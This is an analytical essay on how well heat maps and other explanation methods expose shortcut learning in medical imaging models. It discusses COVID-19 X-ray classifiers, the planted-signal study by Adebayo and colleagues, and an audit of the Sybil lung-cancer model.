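Suppose a radiologist outlines a lesion of 400 pixels and the heat map highlights 600, 200 of them inside the lesion. Together the two areas cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the score is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose the 400-pixel lesion lies entirely within one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, and the map highlights exactly that cell. That is the best possible choice of cell, but the cell covers 1,024 pixels, so the score is only 400 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.39.

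The score also depends on the cutoff the developer chooses for counting a pixel as highlighted. In the example with a score of 0.25, a stricter cutoff might leave only the 200 highlighted pixels inside the lesion. The score would then rise to 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5, although neither the network nor the heat map had changed. Anyone who uses the measure needs to set the cutoff in advance and report it.

Pixel accuracy is a reasonable standard for a network trained to outline structures. The one that Teixeira and colleagues trained to outline lungs scored about 0.97 on this measure, although lungs are much larger than most lesions and so easier to match. A classifier, however, may need only part of a lesion to reach the right answer, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only that part. For Grad-CAM, it makes more sense to check on many images whether the brightest cells overlap the lesions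 at all.

### Keeping the network inside the lungs

Five of the 25 papers tried to prevent the problem with the collarbones by removing everything except the lungs from the image. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that this may not help when cables or tubes lie over the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues tested the approach on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, divided into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They trained three kinds of network on the full images and again on the lungs alone.

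The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The best score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on lungs alone. The heat maps, which the researchers combined across all test images instead of choosing a few examples, suggest why. The networks given full images often concentrated on the upper corners, where X-rays tend to have captions such as "AP Portable", while those given only the lungs mostly concentrated on the lungs. The lower score is therefore probably more trustworthy, though some of the drop may come from missing lung tissue, because the outlines left out the area where the lungs and heart overlap.

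Teixeira and colleagues then trained networks to identify an image's source instead of the disease. The average F1 score for the two main sources, the Montreal collection and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) collection, was 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on lungs alone. For the RSNA images, it was still 0.91 on lungs alone, and they conclude that a strong bias remains.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because source and disease were closely linked. The Montreal collection supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, and the RSNA supplied 2,000 of the 2,175 others and no COVID-19 images. A network that detected COVID-19 perfectly but couldn't recognise sources would score about 0.78 for Montreal and 0.96 for the RSNA on this dataset if it assigned every COVID-19 image to Montreal and everything else to the RSNA. The best real network scored 0.89 and 0.98 on full images,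 so it must have used something besides the disease. On lungs alone it scored 0.65 and 0.91, which a network could reach just by detecting COVID-19 fairly well. Removing the background clearly reduced the source bias, but we can't tell from these figures how much was left.

Testing networks on images from other sources gives better evidence of whether they identify COVID-19 or the source. Teixeira and colleagues trained networks on COVID-19 images from Montreal and tested them on COVID-19 images from two other collections, then did the reverse, using only the lungs. The best average F1 score was 0.74, which they take as evidence that the network was identifying COVID-19 and not the source. But the RSNA supplied most of the images without COVID-19 in both halves of the data (1,000 of 1,156 in one and 1,000 of 1,019 in the other), so a network could still have done well by recognising RSNA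 images and labelling them all as not COVID-19.

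## How far explanations can expose a faulty model

The Warsaw team could judge only published pictures. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own networks for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, so they could also change an X-ray and see how the prediction changed. Their preprint came out in autumn 2020, shortly before the Warsaw one, and a journal version followed in 2021.

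### Swapping the letters on an X-ray

They built their main dataset as was common at the time. All the COVID-19 images, 408 X-rays of 262 patients, came from the Montreal collection. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The published models they imitated include COVID-Net and the network of Brunese and colleagues, whose heat map is one of the four pictures the Warsaw team reprinted.

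The networks did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost about half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer for training because its images with and without COVID-19 came from one region. But networks trained on it also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other one. The Spanish images without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while those with it came from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

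Such a drop could have causes other than shortcuts. The researchers tried two simpler networks, which might have coped better, but the gap remained. The Spanish labels might also have been harder to predict, because they came from laboratory tests and some infected people have normal-looking lungs. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They didn't rule out that a network relying on real lesions could also do worse on images that another hospital has processed differently, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

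To see what the networks used, they made heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which gives every pixel its own value instead of Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's output, x is the X-ray being explained, x′ is a random training image without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends the two images in varying proportions. For each blend, it computes the gradient at the pixel and multiplies it by the difference between the two images at that pixel.

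The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the side markers (the letters that show left and right), the edges of the image, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. As a second method, the researchers trained a pair of generative networks to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

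The researchers then tested the markers' effect by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised them more for the negative one. The test used a single pair of images, but it is much better evidence than a heat map alone.

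Moving the collarbones and shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, where they tend to be in the Montreal images, multiplied the odds by about 700. This could explain why Ucar and Korkmaz's heat map highlighted collarbones, although DeGrave and colleagues did not test that network.

### What an external test can miss

Some shortcuts also work on images from a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection of an X-ray, and these networks still worked on the other dataset. If more of the COVID-19 patients are men in both datasets, a network that responds to sex will do better than chance on both. The difference in positioning between patients with and without COVID-19 also existed in both datasets. Shortcuts can therefore raise a network's score on external data, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks'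 performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is partly a judgement, because they showed that such cues carry over but did not measure how much of the external score depended on them.

One question on the checklist is whether the model was tested on a different database. A large drop in performance on the new database is a strong warning, but a good result only makes it less likely that the model depends on shortcuts peculiar to the first source. A stricter question would be whether the new database removes those shortcuts, for example by having COVID-19 and other images from the same machines, with the same mix of projections, ages and sexes.

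### Planting a shortcut on purpose

DeGrave and colleagues wanted explanations to be a condition for using a model in a clinic. But they had some idea of what to look for, since earlier research had linked a pneumonia network's predictions to text on X-rays. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who have no idea what to look for.

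They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In one case, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network had not assigned to the linked class, added the signal, and calculated a spurious score:

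images that move to the linked class ÷ all images tested

If the tag moves 180 out of 200 hands into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They therefore knew which networks were faulty, while readers of a published heat map don't know whether the network behind it is.

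They then compared heat maps from the two kinds of network, using a measure of visual similarity on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. When the tag was in the image, the maps from spurious networks were fairly similar to an ideal map that marks only the tag. For hands, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it, where a heat map can't highlight it. For hand images without the tag, maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a failure to reveal the fault. By their rule of thumb, the first three scores indicate weak similarity, so the maps did differ, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

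The maps also gave false alarms. On hand images with the tag, maps from normal networks scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal tag-only map, although the tag rarely changed those networks' predictions. So a bright area over a caption is a good reason to try a test like the marker swap, but doesn't prove that the network relies on the caption. With the blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew about the blur.

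Finally, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
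|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the spurious model a 3 and people who saw none gave it a 4. The explanations seem to have made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on something, such as a tag, that the user has to think of and define in advance.

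### What radiologists can add

A reasonable defence of the checklist is that a radiologist examining a COVID-19 model, unlike those uninformed participants, knows that the disease should appear in the lungs and can be suspicious of anything an explanation highlights outside them. Developers can also list known artefacts, such as the cables and captions named in the checklist.

Checking heat maps against a list of artefacts can expose a model that relies on collarbones or side markers, but not one that relies on a diffuse shortcut covering the lungs themselves, such as a difference in exposure or JPEG compression, because the heat map would then highlight the lungs and look right. The blurred background was one such shortcut. The list also contains only artefacts that somebody has already noticed.

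In *Position* (2024), Biecek, who co-wrote the checklist, and Samek later made a broader case for using explanations to look for faults. They distinguish between explanations that help lay users trust or challenge a decision and explanations that help experts question a model, find its bugs and fix them, and they argue that researchers have neglected the second purpose. They also object to treating user studies as the ultimate test of an explanation method, since a tool for specialists may fail with people who would never use it. That objection is fair for the dog-breed study but not for the comparison of heat maps, which involved no participants.

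Biecek and Samek's position also conflicts with the Warsaw team's demand for pixel-level accuracy. They warn against treating an expert's outline of a lesion as the one true explanation, because a mismatch between the two may come from a bad model rather than a bad explanation. Such a mismatch is the interesting result for anyone looking for faults in the model. They also write that no fixed set of explanation methods is enough, and recommend examining a model in several complementary ways.

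### Removing and inserting nodules

The Warsaw group continued its research on lung images in a project called xLungs. In 2026, Biecek and the checklist's two radiologists, Szatkowski and Bombiński, put this approach into practice in an audit they wrote with six others. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2026) examined Sybil, a network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose CT scan. Regina Barzilay's group at the MIT Jameel Clinic created Sybil, according to the Centre for Credible AI (2026), where two of the audit's authors work.

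Sybil would easily pass the checklist's question on external testing. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues introduced the model in *Sybil* (2023) and reported an AUROC for cancer within one year of 0.92 on scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial, the source of its training data. On scans from two outside hospitals, it scored 0.86 and 0.94. The MIT Jameel Clinic says that 22 hospitals have installed Sybil.

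The audit team concentrated on nodules, the small lumps in the lung that may be cancer. To remove one, they blanked it out and had a generative network fill the gap. They had trained that network to restore missing parts of CT scans. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lungs, so the network normally fills a gap with healthy tissue. For a scan with N nodules, the team produced all 2ᴺ combinations of nodules present and absent, ran Sybil on each, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

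Sybil's output ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

The output is in log odds, and nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it isn't. The baseline μ is the output for the scan without nodules, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j.

Suppose the output is −3 with no nodules, −2 with only nodule A, −2.5 with only nodule B, and −1 with both. Then A adds 1, B adds 0.5, and the combination adds another 0.5. These outputs convert to a predicted risk of about 27% with both nodules and 5% with neither, so the nodules account for roughly four-fifths of the 27%.

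The formula fitted almost perfectly on most scans, which Sobieski and colleagues take as strong evidence that Sybil treats nodules as separate units whose effects add up. But a perfect fit was often guaranteed. If a scan has one nodule, there are only two outputs to fit, and the formula matches them exactly whatever Sybil does. The same is true of two nodules once the formula includes their interaction, and the larger of the two datasets averages only about 1.5 nodules per scan (6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans). The effects measured for individual nodules don't depend on the claim that those effects add up.

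The team inserted a nodule by copying one from another patient, pasting it into the scan, adding noise, and having the generative network remove the noise so that the nodule blended in. Too little noise left visible seams, while too much changed the nodule. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules to find the best setting. The change in Sybil's output then showed how strongly the model responded to that nodule in that place.

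### Could anyone tell the difference?

The method depends on realistic replacements, because otherwise Sybil might be responding to the editing. The two radiologists tried to pick out the synthetic samples among 40 small cubes of lung, half of them real healthy tissue and half with a nodule removed. Their accuracy of 0.57 was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call everything real. But the test was small, and even if both radiologists judged every cube, making 80 judgements, the result would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.68.

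A network might also detect traces of the replacement that radiologists can't see. Sobieski and colleagues tested this by replacing random areas of lung away from any nodule or other influential region. Sybil's output hardly changed, which is good evidence that such traces had little effect within the lungs. The control doesn't cover replacements outside the lungs, where some of their most striking findings are. They acknowledge that using partly synthetic data is a main limitation of the audit and that the generative network could introduce artefacts.

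### Electrodes and the edge of the lung

Some of Sybil's mistakes were understandable. In one patient without cancer, nodules accounted for 60% of a high predicted risk, and nearly all of that came from a large, dense nodule that would also worry a radiologist. In a patient with cancer, the prediction was correct, but the malignant nodules contributed almost nothing to it. This prediction would still count as a success in an accuracy score. The rest of the scan can legitimately affect a forecast of future risk, for instance if it shows emphysema, but a model is hard to trust when a visible cancer barely affects its prediction.

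To look beyond nodules, the team used Sybil's attention maps, which show the regions the network weights most. They replaced these regions one at a time and in combination. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two symmetrical objects outside the body, which the team identified as ECG electrodes on the chest. They suspect that Sybil has learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. In other scans, it responded to what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, to an enlarged thyroid and to the patient's chin. These are individual cases, and the audit doesn't establish how common they are.

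The audit partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody had to suspect electrodes in advance. However, it can only expose a shortcut that has a definite location. The team found preliminary signs that Sybil's baseline risk rises with a patient's age, perhaps because the network can infer age from bone density. Replacing one small region at a time wouldn't remove a cue spread over the whole skeleton.

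The team also inserted 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, roughly 200,000 tests in total. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, which agrees with medical knowledge, since nodules there are more likely to be malignant. It responded less strongly near the edge of the lung, which is worrying because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, mostly arises there.

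The average effect of distance from the edge was small, explaining 7% of the variation in Sybil's response. The share rose to 46% when the analysis took account of which nodule the team had inserted and let the effect of distance differ between nodules. Only malignant nodules lost influence near the edge. Sobieski and colleagues suspect this happens because such networks pad the borders of an image with zeros, but they haven't tested this.

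### Evidence from outside the team

Sybil's developers do not seem to have published a reply to the audit, and no other group seems to have repeated it. Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) provide the closest independent evidence in *Virtual-Eyes*. They cut the neck and abdomen out of CT scans and ran Sybil on what was left. On 153 test patients, its AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.837. Its sensitivity fell from 0.722 to 0.556, so it found 20 of the 36 cancers instead of 26. In the 2026 conference version, Hoq and colleagues conclude that Sybil relies on "contextual or shortcut features".

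That would fit the audit's findings on objects outside the lungs, but it is weak support. Six patients account for the whole drop in sensitivity, and the preprint describes its significance values as "illustrative". Its text says a second network collapsed after the trimming, but the table shows a slight improvement. All the scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial, which also supplied Sybil's training data, so Sybil may have been trained on some of the test patients. It was also trained on complete scans, so it might do worse on trimmed ones simply because they differ from its training data. Retraining it on trimmed scans would help distinguish that explanation from a shortcut, but Hoq and colleagues tested only the published version.
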